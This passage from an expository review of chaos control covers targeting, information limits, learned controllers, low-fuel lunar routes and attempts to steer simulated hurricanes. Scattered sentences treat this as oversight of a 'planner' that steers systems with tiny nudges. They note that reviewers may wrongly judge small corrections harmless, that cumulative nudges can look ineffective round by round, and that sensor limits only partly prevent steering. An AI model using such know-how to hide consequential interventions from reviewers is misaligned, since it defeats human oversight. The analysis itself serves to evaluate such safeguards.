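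Targeting also works on systems that change continuously. *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992) reports results for chaotic systems with three variables. The target was a stationary state, where the system would stay at rest if undisturbed. In one case the system would typically have taken 10^10 time units to get close to this state without control, and targeting brought it there in about 10. Boccaletti and colleagues explain that such long waits arise because a chaotic system may visit some parts of its attractor only rarely.

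The roughly 25-fold improvement on the ribbon is the best guide to what an operator might expect from a real device. The factors of a billion come from computer models with exactly known equations, and from targets much smaller than most laboratory instruments could distinguish. Also, nobody checked the unaided figure of 10^11 steps by running a system for that long.

### States that small nudges cannot reach

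Targeting changes when a system reaches a state and the order in which it visits its states, but it does not add new states to the attractor. Spano and Ditto, in the Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Reviews* (1993), discuss how an operator might hold the ribbon at a point outside its attractor. They say the difficulty is getting the ribbon there, because it never visits such a point by itself. An operator could alter the attractor with a larger change, but this is no longer targeting.

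Some systems are only partly chaotic. Macau and Grebogi studied a model of a regularly kicked pendulum that loses very little energy between kicks. It has many stable cycles, and which one it settles into depends on the starting state in a very complicated way. Near the boundaries between the sets of starting states that lead to different cycles, the motion is chaotic for a while. Targeting there took the pendulum from one chosen state to another in 30 steps. Once the pendulum has settled into a stable cycle, the effect of a small nudge dies away. Macau and Grebogi therefore propose using ordinary control methods to push the pendulum out of its cycle and into the chaotic region, targeting to cross that region, and ordinary control again to settle it on the new cycle.

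In systems that lose no energy, chaotic regions often consist of layers with partial barriers between them, and a path can spend a very long time in one layer before it passes through a gap. According to Bollt, earlier targeting methods could not cope with this because almost all the paths they tried stayed in the layer where they began. His method starts with a path that reaches the target, however slowly, and shortens it. A long path often returns close to a state it has already visited. Each time, the operator can look for a small nudge that takes the system directly from the first visit to the path after the second, cutting out the loop in between. On the standard map, a widely used model of such systems, this typically reduced the travel time by a factor of 10,000.

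### Lunar flybys and the comet probe

A spacecraft moving under the gravity of two or more large bodies is one of these systems. Engineers used the sensitivity of its path to small perturbations before physicists formulated targeting.

A simplified flyby shows where the sensitivity comes from. Suppose a probe approaches the Moon at 1 kilometre per second, on a line that would miss the Moon's centre by 5,000 kilometres if the Moon had no gravity. The Moon's gravity pulls the probe to within about 360 kilometres of the surface and turns its path by nearly a right angle. Moving the line of approach by one kilometre changes the outgoing direction by about 0.0002 radians. A sideways push of 1 metre per second, given one day before the flyby, moves the line by 86 kilometres and turns the outgoing path by about one degree. Producing the same turn after the flyby would take a push of about 17 metres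 per second. If the probe makes two such flybys, each one amplifies a push given before the first by a similar factor.

NASA's ISEE-3 probe had been observing the solar wind for several years when its controllers decided in 1982 to send it to a comet. They redirected it with a series of small burns and five flybys of the Moon, and it passed through the tail of comet Giacobini–Zinner in September 1985, a little over three years after leaving its original station. Macau (2000), in *Using chaos to guide a spacecraft to the Moon*, attributes the success to the sensitive dependence of motion under the gravity of several bodies, which let small corrections redirect the probe with little fuel. Bollt, who lists the mission among the practical uses of chaos control, puts the journey at more than fifty million miles and calls the meeting with the comet "otherwise impossible" with the remaining fuel.

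The case is weaker evidence for targeting as a procedure, since the controllers planned the route without it. But the case shows that the underlying principle works on a real craft over several years, with people on the ground measuring and correcting as they go.

### Low-fuel routes to the Moon

The standard way to the Moon is a Hohmann transfer. One burn puts the craft on a long ellipse that reaches the Moon, and a second slows it enough for the Moon's gravity to hold it. Engineers compare routes by their total change in velocity, which determines how much fuel the craft must carry. The second burn uses a lot of fuel. Some chaotic routes bring the craft to the Moon so slowly that the Moon's gravity captures it with little or no braking, which engineers call ballistic capture.

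Japan's Hiten flew such a route in 1991. Bollt and Meiss (1995), in *Targeting chaotic orbits to the Moon through recurrence*, explain that the route rescued the mission after the probe originally intended for the Moon was lost. Hiten first travelled far beyond the Moon, to a region where the pulls of the Earth and the Sun nearly balance. A small change of velocity there was enough to send it back to a ballistic capture by the Moon. The trip took about 4.4 months, whereas a Hohmann transfer takes days.

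Koon, Lo and colleagues later found a systematic way to design routes like Hiten's, described in *Low Energy Transfer to the Moon* (2001). They split the problem into two simpler ones, one with the craft, the Sun and the Earth, and the other with the craft, the Earth and the Moon. Each has Lagrange points, where a small craft can keep pace with the two large bodies. Like the OGY fixed point, these points are unstable, with some paths leading towards them and others leading away. A designer can join a path from the first problem to a path from the second, and so get a craft from the Earth to the Moon without a large burn at the end.

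Bollt and Meiss calculated a different route, which stays within the Earth–Moon system and applies Bollt's method of cutting out loops. The craft starts in a circular orbit 59,669 kilometres from the Earth's centre. A first burn raises its energy to just above the level at which a narrow passage opens between the Earth's surroundings and the Moon's. They simulated a single chaotic path at that energy and recorded the state each time it crossed the line through the Earth and the Moon in one direction. One part of the path led from near the Earth to near the Moon but took 10,710 crossings, and cutting out six loops reduced this to 58.

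A rocket engine can change a craft's velocity but can't instantly move it to another position, so Bollt and Meiss allowed corrections only to the velocity. They also had each correction turn the craft without changing its speed, because a different speed would have changed its energy and made the rest of the recorded path useless.

| | Hohmann transfer | Chaotic route |
|---|---|---|
| First burn | 817.4 m/s | 744.4 m/s |
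| Small corrections on the way | none | less than 0.66 m/s in total |
| Final burn at the Moon | 402.5 m/s | 4.5 m/s |
| Total | about 1,220 m/s | about 750 m/s |
| Travel time | 6.61 days | 2.05 years |

Bollt and Meiss mention six loops in one place and four corrections in another, so the number of corrections is uncertain, but the total of 0.66 metres per second allows for six. At the same average pace, the original path, with its 10,710 crossings, would have taken nearly four centuries.

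Most of the 38 per cent saving comes from the final burn, which falls from more than 400 metres per second to less than 5. Bollt and Meiss calculate that a typical chemical rocket could carry 83 per cent more payload with the same amount of fuel. They think the method is worthwhile for freight but probably not for passengers. A later variant shortened the trip but needed a second manoeuvre and more fuel.

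The first burn is almost as large on the chaotic route as on the ordinary one, because the craft needs a certain energy to get through the passage to the Moon, and small corrections that only turn it cannot supply that energy. Both totals leave out the burns needed to reach the starting orbit, which is already more than nine Earth radii from the Earth's centre. Chaos lets the operator choose, with small corrections, among the places that the craft's energy allows it to reach.

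No craft has flown the two-year route. Bollt and Meiss calculated it in a simplified model, with the Moon on a circular orbit and no Sun. They regard this as a normal first stage, after which mission designers add the Sun, the other planets and smaller effects. Low-energy routes that use the Sun's gravity have since become an established option. NASA's twin GRAIL probes took one in 2011, which lasted about three and a half months, and its small CAPSTONE satellite took one in 2022, which lasted about four and a half.

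### Why spaceflight suits the method

The equations of motion for a spacecraft are unusually accurate, because gravity accounts for nearly all the force on a coasting craft and astronomers know the masses and positions of the large bodies very precisely. The ribbon experimenters had to build their model from recordings, but mission designers can calculate a route years ahead and correct it for small effects. A second team with the same equations can also simulate the whole plan before launch.

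A coasting spacecraft also meets almost no friction, and the remaining disturbances, such as the pressure of sunlight, are weak and largely predictable. The engines cause much of the error, because no burn is perfectly accurate. Bollt and Meiss point out that any mission needs occasional corrections for this reason, so a chaotic route adds little to the controllers' work.

Controllers can also measure the state well enough to choose those corrections. Radio tracking can measure a distant probe's speed along the line of sight to well under a millimetre per second, while each correction on the route of Bollt and Meiss is about 110 millimetres per second.

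Finally, the 58 crossings in 2.05 years average one every thirteen days, which leaves plenty of time to track the craft, recalculate the route and send a command.

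## What a controller must know

Spacecraft controllers can steer with small corrections because they know the craft's position, speed and the forces on it very precisely. Operators of most other systems know much less. How much they need to know depends on whether they rely on a single correction or repeated ones.

### A single nudge

Suppose an operator adds a nudge δ to the starting value of the doubling map but knows that value only to within an error ε. After n steps, the nudge has moved the state by 2^n · δ and the error has grown to 2^n · ε. Their ratio is still δ/ε, so waiting has not made the nudge's effect larger relative to the error. In other chaotic systems, the two also typically grow at the same rate while both are small. An operator who acts earlier can use a smaller nudge, but must know the state more precisely by the same factor.

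If the operator wants the state to land in a window of width 0.01 after 20 steps, the final error can be at most 0.005, so the initial error can be at most 0.005 / 2^20, or about 5 parts in a billion. The largest nudge needed over 20 steps is about one part in a million, so the operator must know the state about two hundred times more precisely than that. Acting 30 steps ahead instead shrinks the largest nudge to about one part in a billion and the permitted error to about 5 parts in a trillion. The factor is still two hundred because it depends only on the width of the window.

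An operator with less precise knowledge has less choice of outcome. If the error is a tenth of the largest permitted nudge, then by the time the nudge can reach every part of the range, the error covers a tenth of the range on either side of the target. The operator can then choose roughly which fifth of the range the state will land in, and waiting longer only makes the aim worse. If the error is as large as the nudge, the operator changes the outcome but cannot choose the new one.

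Besides measuring the starting state accurately, the operator must deliver the nudge to within 5 parts in a billion, or about half a per cent of its largest size. If the map used for the calculation is wrong by a small amount η at every step, the errors add up to about 2^20 · η by the end, so η can't exceed 5 parts in a billion either. The same limit applies to any unforeseen outside disturbance near the start. All these errors share the same allowance of 0.005, so in practice each must be smaller still.

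Therefore, even in a sensitive system, a planner that proposes one tiny action to produce a distant effect needs very precise knowledge. It must know the system's state and rules, and every other influence of similar size, with errors much smaller than the action itself. Otherwise, it can't predict whether the action will have the intended effect.

### Repeated corrections

The feedback plan that holds the doubling map on a cycle needs measurements accurate only to 0.001. That accuracy is also enough to reach the window of width 0.01, whereas a single nudge made twenty steps ahead would need measurements about two hundred thousand times more accurate.

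The operator waits until nine steps remain, then works out which path leads from there to the target. A nudge of less than 0.002 moves the state onto that path, as far as the operator can tell. The true state may be off by 0.001, an error that grows to 0.002 by the next step. The operator then measures again, corrects by at most 0.003, and repeats until the end. At step 20 the state is within 0.002 of the target, well inside the window. These corrections are about three thousand times larger than the single nudge would have been, but still only 0.3 per cent of the range.

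Feedback works even with a coarse instrument because each step of the doubling map reveals one more binary digit of the starting value. An operator who keeps measuring can read each digit when it becomes large enough to see, but one who acts only once must know all the relevant digits at the start. With repeated measurement, the size of the corrections depends on measurement precision and hardly at all on how far away the target is.

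This advantage disappears if the observations arrive late. Suppose each measurement reaches the operator three steps after it was made. The error of 0.001 has by then grown to 0.008, and it doubles again before the next correction takes effect, so the operator can hold the state only within about 0.016. With a delay of ten steps, the error has grown to the whole range and the measurement is useless. Each round of observing and correcting must therefore take much less time than the predictability horizon.

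An operator can afford to miss some corrections. Prasad, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement and feedback-driven adaptive dynamics in the classical and quantum kicked top*, calculated how many, using a model of a spinning body that receives regular kicks. At each time step, chance decides whether the system takes an ordinary chaotic step, which multiplies a small deviation by a factor s greater than 1, or the controller acts and multiplies the deviation by a factor a less than 1. The deviation shrinks in the long run if the controller acts in more than a fraction

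p_c = ln s / (ln s + ln(1/a))

of the steps. This is the point at which the average of the logarithms of the two factors is zero. If chaotic steps double the deviation and corrections halve it, the controller must act in more than half of the steps. If each correction removes nine tenths of the deviation, 23 per cent is enough. In the non-quantum version of the model, the formula agreed closely with simulations.

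Control is unreliable just above this threshold. If the deviation doubles in each step without a correction and halves in each step with one, a typical deviation shrinks once the controller acts in more than half of the steps, but the average deviation shrinks only above two thirds. Between these fractions, long runs without a correction are rare, but the deviation grows enough during them to keep the average from shrinking. An operator near the threshold can therefore expect occasional large excursions, like the bursts that noise causes in the OGY method.

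### How many bits a controller needs

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate of information that feedback needs to work. Several groups developed it around 2000, with Girish Nair and Robin Evans among the main contributors. It applies to linear systems, and a chaotic system is approximately linear near an unstable periodic orbit.

Suppose the controller knows only that the state lies somewhere in an interval of length L along the unstable direction. One step of the system stretches this interval to s · L, where s is the size of the growth factor. From a message of R bits, the controller can at best learn which of 2^R equal parts of the interval contains the state, which leaves an interval of length s · L / 2^R. If 2^R is smaller than s, the controller's uncertainty grows at every step whatever it does. If 2^R is larger, the controller can keep the state near its target. The controller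 therefore needs more than log₂ s bits per step.

If the system has several unstable directions, the required number of bits per step is the sum of log₂ of their growth factors. Stable directions need no information, because deviations there die away on their own. For the logistic map at r = 3.8, where the slope at the fixed point is −1.8, the minimum is 0.85 bits per step. A controller can meet this on average, for instance by receiving six bits every seven steps, because seven steps stretch the interval by a factor of 61 and six bits divide it into 64 parts. The doubling map requires one bit per step, which matches the one new binary digit that each step reveals.

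These numbers are small, and any ordinary sensor supplies far more. The requirement is harder to meet when many directions are unstable at once, when the system changes quickly, or when the available sensors measure something that hardly depends on the unstable directions. The theorem gives only the minimum information needed to keep the state from diverging. Holding the state close to an orbit despite noise takes more.

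The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published a related limit in 2000. They measured disorder by entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers needed to pin down the system's state. A system that is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 cells has an entropy of about ten bits. They proved that for each bit a controller observes about the system, it can remove at most one bit of entropy more than the best controller that observes nothing.

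In the doubling map, a controller that adds a fixed number without observing the state cannot reduce the disorder. If the state was equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 cells, it still is afterwards. A controller that observes three bits can at best narrow the possibilities to about 125 cells. Near a chosen cycle, stretching adds one bit of disorder at every step, so the controller must observe at least one bit per step to keep the disorder from growing. The data-rate theorem gives the same minimum.

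The part of the limit about controllers without observations matters because some actions create order without any knowledge of the state. For example, lowering r in the logistic map from 3.8 to 2.0 removes all the disorder without any measurement. The two results imply that a planner without sensors can't choose among the many behaviours of a chaotic system while leaving the chaos in place, but neither implies that such a planner is harmless. Restricting a planner's sensors can therefore work as a safeguard against steering, but not against blunt changes such as lowering r.

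Observing a chaotic system and steering it are closely related problems. Forecasters use observations to keep a weather model in step with the real atmosphere, a process called data assimilation. In *A New Principle for Controlling the “Butterfly Effect”*, from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, the weather scientist Takemasa Miyoshi argues that data assimilation and the control of chaos are mathematical twins, because both use small corrections, either to pull a model towards nature or to pull nature towards a chosen path. If Miyoshi is right, people who are good at tracking a chaotic system already have much of what they need to steer it.

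### Corrections weaker than the noise

To hold a system in one exact state, a controller needs corrections at least as strong as the disturbances it works against. It can use weaker corrections if it only has to keep the system inside a region. *From Basins to Safe Sets* (Valle, Wagemakers and Sanjuán, 2026) describes this second approach, which physicists call partial control. It suits systems with transient chaos, which behave chaotically for a while and then settle into regular motion or leave the region.

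A simple map shows how this is possible. A state x below 1/2 moves to 3x, and a state above 1/2 moves to 3(1 − x). Any state between 1/3 and 2/3 therefore leaves the range from 0 to 1, which the operator wants to prevent. After each step, a random disturbance moves the state by up to 1/2 in either direction. The operator then sees the new state and may correct it.

The operator uses two safe points, 1/6 and 5/6, which the map sends to 1/2. The disturbance then moves the state to somewhere between 0 and 1, where the nearer safe point is at most 1/3 away. The operator moves the state to that point, and the cycle repeats. The operator can thus keep the state in the range forever with corrections of at most 1/3, although the disturbances can be as large as 1/2. An operator who always returned to 1/6 would sometimes need a correction of 5/6. The method also works on smaller scales. With safe points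 at 1/18, 5/18, 13/18 and 17/18, corrections of at most 1/9 can counter disturbances of up to 1/6.

Partial control does not let the operator choose the system's state. At each step the nearest safe point depends on the disturbance, so the path through the region stays random. Partial control is an exception to the rule that strong noise overwhelms weak corrections, but the operator must still observe each disturbance before responding to it. A planner that only wanted to keep a system away from some outcome could use partial control, so a reviewer would be mistaken to judge the corrections harmless just because they were smaller than the system's ordinary disturbances.

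In realistic systems, the difficulty is finding the safe points. Valle and colleagues describe a safety function, which gives, for each state, the smallest limit on corrections that can keep the system in the region from then on. The safe set consists of the states where this value is within the operator's limit. The standard method computes the function by repeatedly sweeping the whole region at high resolution. With 1,000 grid points per variable, a system with four variables needs a trillion points.

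Neural networks may reduce this burden. Valle and colleagues report that a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, can estimate the safety function from short recorded stretches of a system's path, without knowing its equations. On maps with one variable, its mean squared error was around 0.0001, or a typical error of about 0.01 in the size of the required correction. The calculation took about as long as the standard method. They expect the advantage to grow in systems with more variables, but consider this an open problem because researchers have trained such networks mostly on small maps.

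*Controlling Transient Chaos in the Lorenz System with Machine Learning* (2025) applies similar ideas to Lorenz's three equations, at a setting where the chaos eventually dies out and the system comes to rest at one of two points. The aim is to keep the system inside a chosen region so that the chaos continues indefinitely. The controller learns an approximate one-variable map from recorded paths with noise levels of 0.01 and 0.1.

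### Learning the system from data and trials

Operators who lack good equations for a system must learn its behaviour from measurements, as the operators of the magnetic ribbon did. Since 2024, several groups have tried to automate this step with machine learning. Their controllers differ in what they achieve and in how much contact with the system they need beforehand.

*Controlling Dynamical Systems into Unseen Target States Using Machine Learning* (2024) describes a controller that relies mainly on recordings of the system. It uses a form of reservoir computing, in which only the final set of weights is fitted to data. The controller was trained on four recordings of the Lorenz system, with the parameter ρ at 100.0, 100.1, 100.2 and 100.3, and learned to predict the system's behaviour at nearby values of ρ outside the training data. It then steered the system towards the predicted behaviour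 by applying a force proportional to the difference between the actual and predicted states. Four recordings is very little data, but the training values were also very close together, so the test does not show that such a controller could predict behaviour far from its data.

The controller in *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (Ravishankar, Restrepo and Skardal, 2026) must be trained on the system's recorded responses to known test pushes before it can control the system. It learns to work out the push from the system's state and recent history. The network has 200 units with fixed random connections, and training is a single least-squares calculation. If a parameter of the system later drifts, the effect resembles an unknown push. The controller estimates this push and, after a short delay, applies the opposite one.

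The controller was tested on simulated systems with three and eight variables. One system normally follows a regular cycle but becomes chaotic when one parameter rises from 0.34 to 0.42. With the controller on, it stayed close to the original cycle. In another test, all three parameters of the Lorenz system fluctuated at random, and the controller kept the system close to its usual attractor. When the equations and the normal parameter values were known, the control calculation also gave the current values of the drifting parameters in real time, so the operator learned more about the system while controlling it.

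The method's test pushes are themselves interventions, which matters for oversight. When Ravishankar and colleagues wanted to preserve a chaotic attractor instead of a cycle, they halved the test pushes and slowed the controller's response to keep the system from diverging. The method also doesn't limit the size of later corrections, so it is evidence that a controller can work without knowing the system's equations, but not that it can do so using only small pushes.

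*Iterative Learning Control of Fast, Nonlinear, Oscillatory Dynamics* (2024) describes a controller that chooses a setting, observes the result, updates a statistical model of how the setting affects the outcome, and then chooses the next setting to try. In one test on the Lorenz system, it started from five measurements and ran four further trials. It needs few trials because it looks for one good setting of the system's parameters and does not track the state from moment to moment. But it must be able to run the system repeatedly, which is possible with a laboratory device but not with, for example, a particular week of weather.

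Reinforcement learning needs many more trials. The controller tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that score well. *Model-free Control of Chaos with Continuous Deep Q-learning* (2019) explains that a controller without a model has to explore its options over all the possible states, which makes training a neural network slow. The paper instead uses recorded data to find a small region that contains the desired orbit, then lets the controller learn only there. This is close to the OGY method, which also acts only near the chosen orbit.

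*Chaos and Parrondo's paradox* (Pires, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example, a 2025 controller for the Lorenz system by Lin Li, Jizhou Li and Takemasa Miyoshi. At each moment, the controller could only leave ρ at its normal value of 28 or raise it by 1 per cent. Its score fell with the square of the distance from a target state, and it earned a bonus whenever the system entered a small region around the target. The trained controller switched ρ so that the chaos disappeared and the system settled into a regular cycle. According to Pires and colleagues, this cycle did not exist in the original system, whereas the OGY method holds the system on an orbit that was already there.

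The result is surprising because each permitted increase in ρ from 28 would, if kept up, leave the Lorenz system at least as chaotic as before. Only the timing of the increases produced order. A reviewer who predicted the outcome of the sequence from the effect of a steady 1 per cent increase would have been wrong.

Pires and colleagues give no figure for the amount of training. Proximal policy optimisation, the method that Li, Li and Miyoshi used, generally learns from a very large number of trials, which is practical only in simulation. A controller trained in a simulator gets no information about the real system beyond what the simulator contains, so someone must still supply good equations or a good learned model. The alternative is to train on the real system, which means a long period of trial and error that other people could observe.

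People can sometimes learn a simple control rule from a trained controller. In *Restoring Chaos Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a controller learned to keep the Lorenz system chaotic when it would otherwise have come to rest. It mostly lowered the parameter ρ when the system's velocity in the z direction was negative. The paper turns this pattern into a one-line rule that lowers ρ by a tenth whenever that velocity is negative. A reviewer could read and test this rule much more easily than the trained network.

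### Small errors in the model

A controller's knowledge will be slightly wrong, whether it comes from equations or from training, and chaotic systems differ greatly in how much this matters. *A New Route to Chaos through the Geometric Composition of Non-Normal Amplification* (Sornette, Saiprasad and Troude, 2026) compares several control methods on a simulated loop of light. A parameter β sets how strongly the light's brightness shifts its phase on each trip round the loop. Every method could adjust the phase by at most 0.0001 radians per trip, about ten thousand times less than the shift the light produces by itself.

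One method, of the OGY type, held the light on an unstable orbit of ten trips chosen beforehand. Another was a new feedback rule with no target orbit. On each trip it compares three options, the full nudge in either direction and no nudge at all. It forecasts how much a tiny difference would grow over the next ten trips under each option, then takes the one with the least growth. The system then settles on a regular cycle. Each method was designed for β = 3.0836, then tested at 25 values from 3.0830 to 3.0842. A method counted as successful at a given value only if it worked from all 16 starting states.

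| Method | Values of β at which it worked, out of 25 | Typical size of nudge at β = 3.0836 (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| New feedback rule, same design throughout | 23 | 0.0001 |
| OGY-type control, redesigned at every value | 11 | not given |
| One constant shift of the phase | 3 | 0.00002 |
| Replay of the new rule's nudges, without looking at the state | 2 | not given |
| OGY-type control, same design throughout | 1 | 0.0000000004 |

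The OGY-type method was by far the gentlest at 3.0836, the value the researchers designed it for. It acted on only about a tenth of the trips, and its typical nudge was more than 200,000 times smaller than the new rule's. But it failed at all the other values tested, the nearest of which was only 0.00005 away, or 16 parts in a million.

The limit on the size of the nudges, which left them too small to make up for errors in the controller's model, probably explains much of the failure. Changing β moves the orbit, so a controller that still aims for the old one has to counteract the system's own motion on every trip. At the ends of the tested range, the change in β alone shifts the phase by more than the largest permitted nudge. When the method was redesigned for each value of β, with the orbit located again and the corrections recalculated, it succeeded at 11 values. It failed at the other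 14 even with the correct model, so an accurate model was necessary here but not sufficient.

The new feedback rule was less sensitive to errors, though only within narrow limits. In a further test by Sornette and colleagues, the rule used β = 3.08660 while the true value ranged from 3.08658 to 3.08710, and it suppressed the chaos in all 848 runs. The largest error was less than two parts in ten thousand. At the worst value, control was very weak, and small differences took about 20,000 trips to shrink by a factor of 2.7, compared with about three when the assumed value was correct. Sornette and colleagues do not claim that their rule is better overall, since it uses much larger nudges and acts almost all the time. All the tests were simulations in which the controller was given the exact state of the light.

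Replaying the nudges that had worked at β = 3.0836 succeeded at only 2 of the 25 values, so the rule's success depended on choosing each nudge from the current state. The constant shift removed the chaos at 3.0836 without sensors, and with a smaller nudge than the feedback rule's, because a slight shift there happens to make a regular cycle of 30 trips stable. Finding such a shift requires knowing the system well or trying many shifts, and this one failed at 22 of the 25 values.

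Controlling the magnetic ribbon required much less precise knowledge than controlling the loop of light. The ribbon's operators could adjust the field by up to 9 per cent, while the light's controllers could change the phase by only about one part in ten thousand. Larger nudges leave more room for errors in the model. A planner that wants its actions to look negligible is limited to small nudges, so it needs to know the system better.

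## The weather as a test of steering a large system

The weather is much harder to steer than a ribbon, a laser or a coasting spacecraft. Physicists know the equations for air, heat and moisture, and instruments on satellites, balloons, aircraft and the ground measure the atmosphere around the clock. But a global forecasting model has to track at least hundreds of millions of numbers, and nearly all of them contain errors at the start of each forecast.

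People hoped to control the weather before chaos theory existed. The mathematician John von Neumann, whose group made the first computer forecasts in 1950, expected computers to make weather control possible too. The physicist Freeman Dyson later recalled a talk in which von Neumann proposed predicting the processes that resist small disturbances and controlling those that don't, using aircraft to disturb the air at the right points. This plan depends on working out which disturbance will have the desired effect.

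Early experimenters tried to change clouds directly instead. According to *Climate Modification Schemes*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, researchers studied weather modification heavily from 1945 into the 1970s, then mostly abandoned the visionary projects in the middle of that decade. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) describe a well-known attempt in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*. In September 1961, an aircraft carried eight canisters of silver iodide into the ring of tall clouds around the eye of Tropical Cyclone Esther, and a second aircraft then measured less kinetic energy nearby. Project Stormfury tested such seeding from 1962 to 1981 but never established a reliable effect. Storms also strengthen and weaken on their own, so a storm that weakens after seeding is little evidence that the seeding worked.

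### Weakening a simulated hurricane

Ross Hoffman, a meteorologist at the American firm Atmospheric and Environmental Research, recast the idea in terms of chaos in a 2002 paper, *Controlling the Global Weather*. He argued that the more accurately people can observe and forecast the atmosphere, the smaller the changes they will need to control it. His group then calculated such changes for simulations of two 1992 hurricanes, Iniki in Hawaii and Andrew in Florida.

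Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues, in *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*, describe the method. They adapted 4D-Var, a technique that forecasting centres use to prepare their forecasts. It searches for the smallest change to the model's starting state that makes the model agree with several hours of observations. Hoffman's group made it minimise a different quantity:

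cost = (size of the change at the start) + w · (wind damage later)

The first term adds up the squared changes at every point of the model's grid. The second measures wind damage, which is zero below 25 metres per second, becomes total at 90, and counts for more where property is more valuable. The weight w sets how large a change is worth making to avoid a given amount of damage.

For Hurricane Iniki, Hoffman and colleagues let the program change only temperatures, at a single instant, and counted the damage six hours later. By then the winds had dropped to around 25 metres per second or less, but they picked up again rapidly afterwards. For Hurricane Andrew, they counted the damage every quarter of an hour from the fourth hour to the sixth. The storm was weaker throughout those two hours, but by the eighth hour damaging winds were spreading inland. They concluded that an operator would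 have to repeat the treatment.

An earlier simulation by the same researchers moved Hurricane Iniki instead of weakening it. Time magazine reported that changing wind speeds by up to 5 miles per hour sent the eye of the simulated storm 60 miles west of Kauai, the island the real hurricane had devastated.

Changes of this size look modest on a weather map, but Hoffman and colleagues call the energy needed to make them "enormous". In *A 4D-Var study on the potential of weather control*, Henderson, Hoffman and colleagues (2005) looked for the smallest temperature changes that would weaken Hurricane Andrew over southern Florida, and found that even these would take a large amount of energy.

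The air above each square metre of ground weighs about ten tonnes, and warming it by 1 °C takes about 10 million joules. Warming all the air over a square 100 kilometres on a side, which is small for a hurricane, by 1 °C therefore takes about 10^17 joules. The group suggested that satellites might one day beam solar power down as microwaves to heat chosen parts of the atmosphere, with a typical station delivering 6 gigawatts. One such station would need more than six months to supply that much energy, whereas the program made its changes instantly.

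A perturbation that is tiny compared with the atmosphere can still be huge by human standards, so a reviewer would easily notice a plan that needed one.

The energy required might fall as models improve. Hoffman and colleagues found that halving the model's grid spacing more than halved the energy. If this continued for five more halvings, from 20 kilometres to about 0.6, the six months would shrink to six days or less. Nobody knows whether the trend continues that far. Even so, the group thought that control of large-scale weather might be 40 to 50 years away.

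These experiments also gave the program an unrealistic advantage. The group treated the simulation without intervention as reality, so the program had a perfect forecast of the untreated storm. As a partial check, they put the changes calculated for Andrew on the 20-kilometre grid into a more detailed model with a 7-kilometre grid. The changes still worked, but the group again had a perfect forecast in each model. Sawada and colleagues object that such experiments assume unlimited predictability, and so cannot reliably find the small changes that exploit chaos.

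### Control with imperfect forecasts

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, designed a test that removes this advantage. One simulation represents nature, and the controller receives only inaccurate measurements of it, as a forecaster does.

They used Lorenz's three equations, whose solution keeps crossing between two halves of an attractor that look like the wings of a butterfly. The controller's task was to keep nature on one wing. Nature advances in small time steps, and one circuit of a wing takes about 75 of them. The experiment repeats the following cycle:

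1. Every eight steps, the controller measures nature, with a typical error of 1.4 in each variable. It combines the measurement with its previous forecast, which reduces the error in its estimate of the state to about 0.32.
2. It makes three forecasts from slightly different starting states, all equally likely given what it knows.
3. If all three forecasts stay on the chosen wing, the controller does nothing until the next measurement.
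4. If any forecast crosses to the other wing, the controller compares it with one that stays. The difference between the two sets the direction of a nudge.
5. The controller applies a nudge of fixed size to nature at each of the next seven steps, then measures again.

Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 trials for each combination of settings. Each trial lasted 8,000 steps, or about 107 circuits, and succeeded only if nature never changed wings. The results below are for forecasts four circuits long and nudges to all three variables.

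| Size of each nudge | Successes out of 40, measuring all three variables | Successes out of 40, measuring only x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 39 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 39 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 33 | 39 |
| 0.3 | 29 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 36 |

Control fails almost completely with nudges of 0.02 and almost always succeeds with nudges of 0.03. Nudges larger than that do worse. The uncontrolled system moves by about 0.96 per step, so a nudge of 0.5 is large by comparison, and the controller often applies one because of a false alarm. Small nudges after a false alarm do little harm.

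The length of the forecasts matters as much as the size of the nudges. The controller rarely succeeded with forecasts of less than about two and a half circuits, and generally did better with longer ones. Nudges in random directions were ineffective.

More surprisingly, the controller did better when it measured only one variable, even though its estimate of the state was nearly three times worse. Miyoshi and Sun do not explain this. A likely reason is that a less certain estimate produces more widely spread forecasts, so at least one crosses sooner and the controller starts acting earlier.

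Nudges of about 0.04 worked even when the controller could change only one suitable variable. Each is an eighth of the error in the controller's estimate of the state and about 3 per cent of the measurement error, so a single nudge could not determine the outcome. But the controller nudges seven times between measurements, which adds up to as much as 0.28, and a forecast of four circuits gives it up to 37 rounds of measuring and nudging before a crossing. It also only needs to keep nature on one wing, which is much easier than bringing it to an exact state.

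Miyoshi and Sun then removed some of the nudges to see which mattered. When the nudges were small, control was much less successful without those that had failed to prevent a predicted crossing. The effects of these nudges had apparently added up over many rounds. A reviewer who checked each round separately would have concluded that many of the necessary nudges had no effect.

The controller still has one advantage in this test, because it forecasts with exactly the equations that nature follows. Small errors in a controller's equations can make some methods fail entirely.

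### From three variables to a cyclone

Sawada (2024), in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems*, introduced Ensemble Kalman Control and tested it on the same three equations. The controller makes many forecasts and treats the desired outcome as if it were a measurement of the future. It then calculates which small change to the present state would agree best with that measurement, from how differences between the forecasts at the start relate to differences at the end. Miyoshi and Sun's method compares only two forecasts and does not work with forecasts shorter than 200 steps. Sawada's method works with shorter forecasts, and with forecasts of 300 steps it needs smaller nudges than theirs.

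Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, moved to a larger system, a ring of variables, usually 40, that represent some atmospheric quantity at points around a circle of latitude. Each variable affects its neighbours, and occasionally one reaches an extreme value. The controller prevented such extremes with small nudges, using imperfect measurements of only some of the variables.

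Much of this research comes from Japan, where the government's Moonshot research programme aims to make extreme wind and rain less dangerous by 2050, partly by modifying the weather. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024), another study of the Lorenz-96 model, received Moonshot funding. Discover's *Scientists' Research Attempts to Target Typhoons* reports that a related Japanese project, Typhoon Shot, is investigating whether people can control typhoons.

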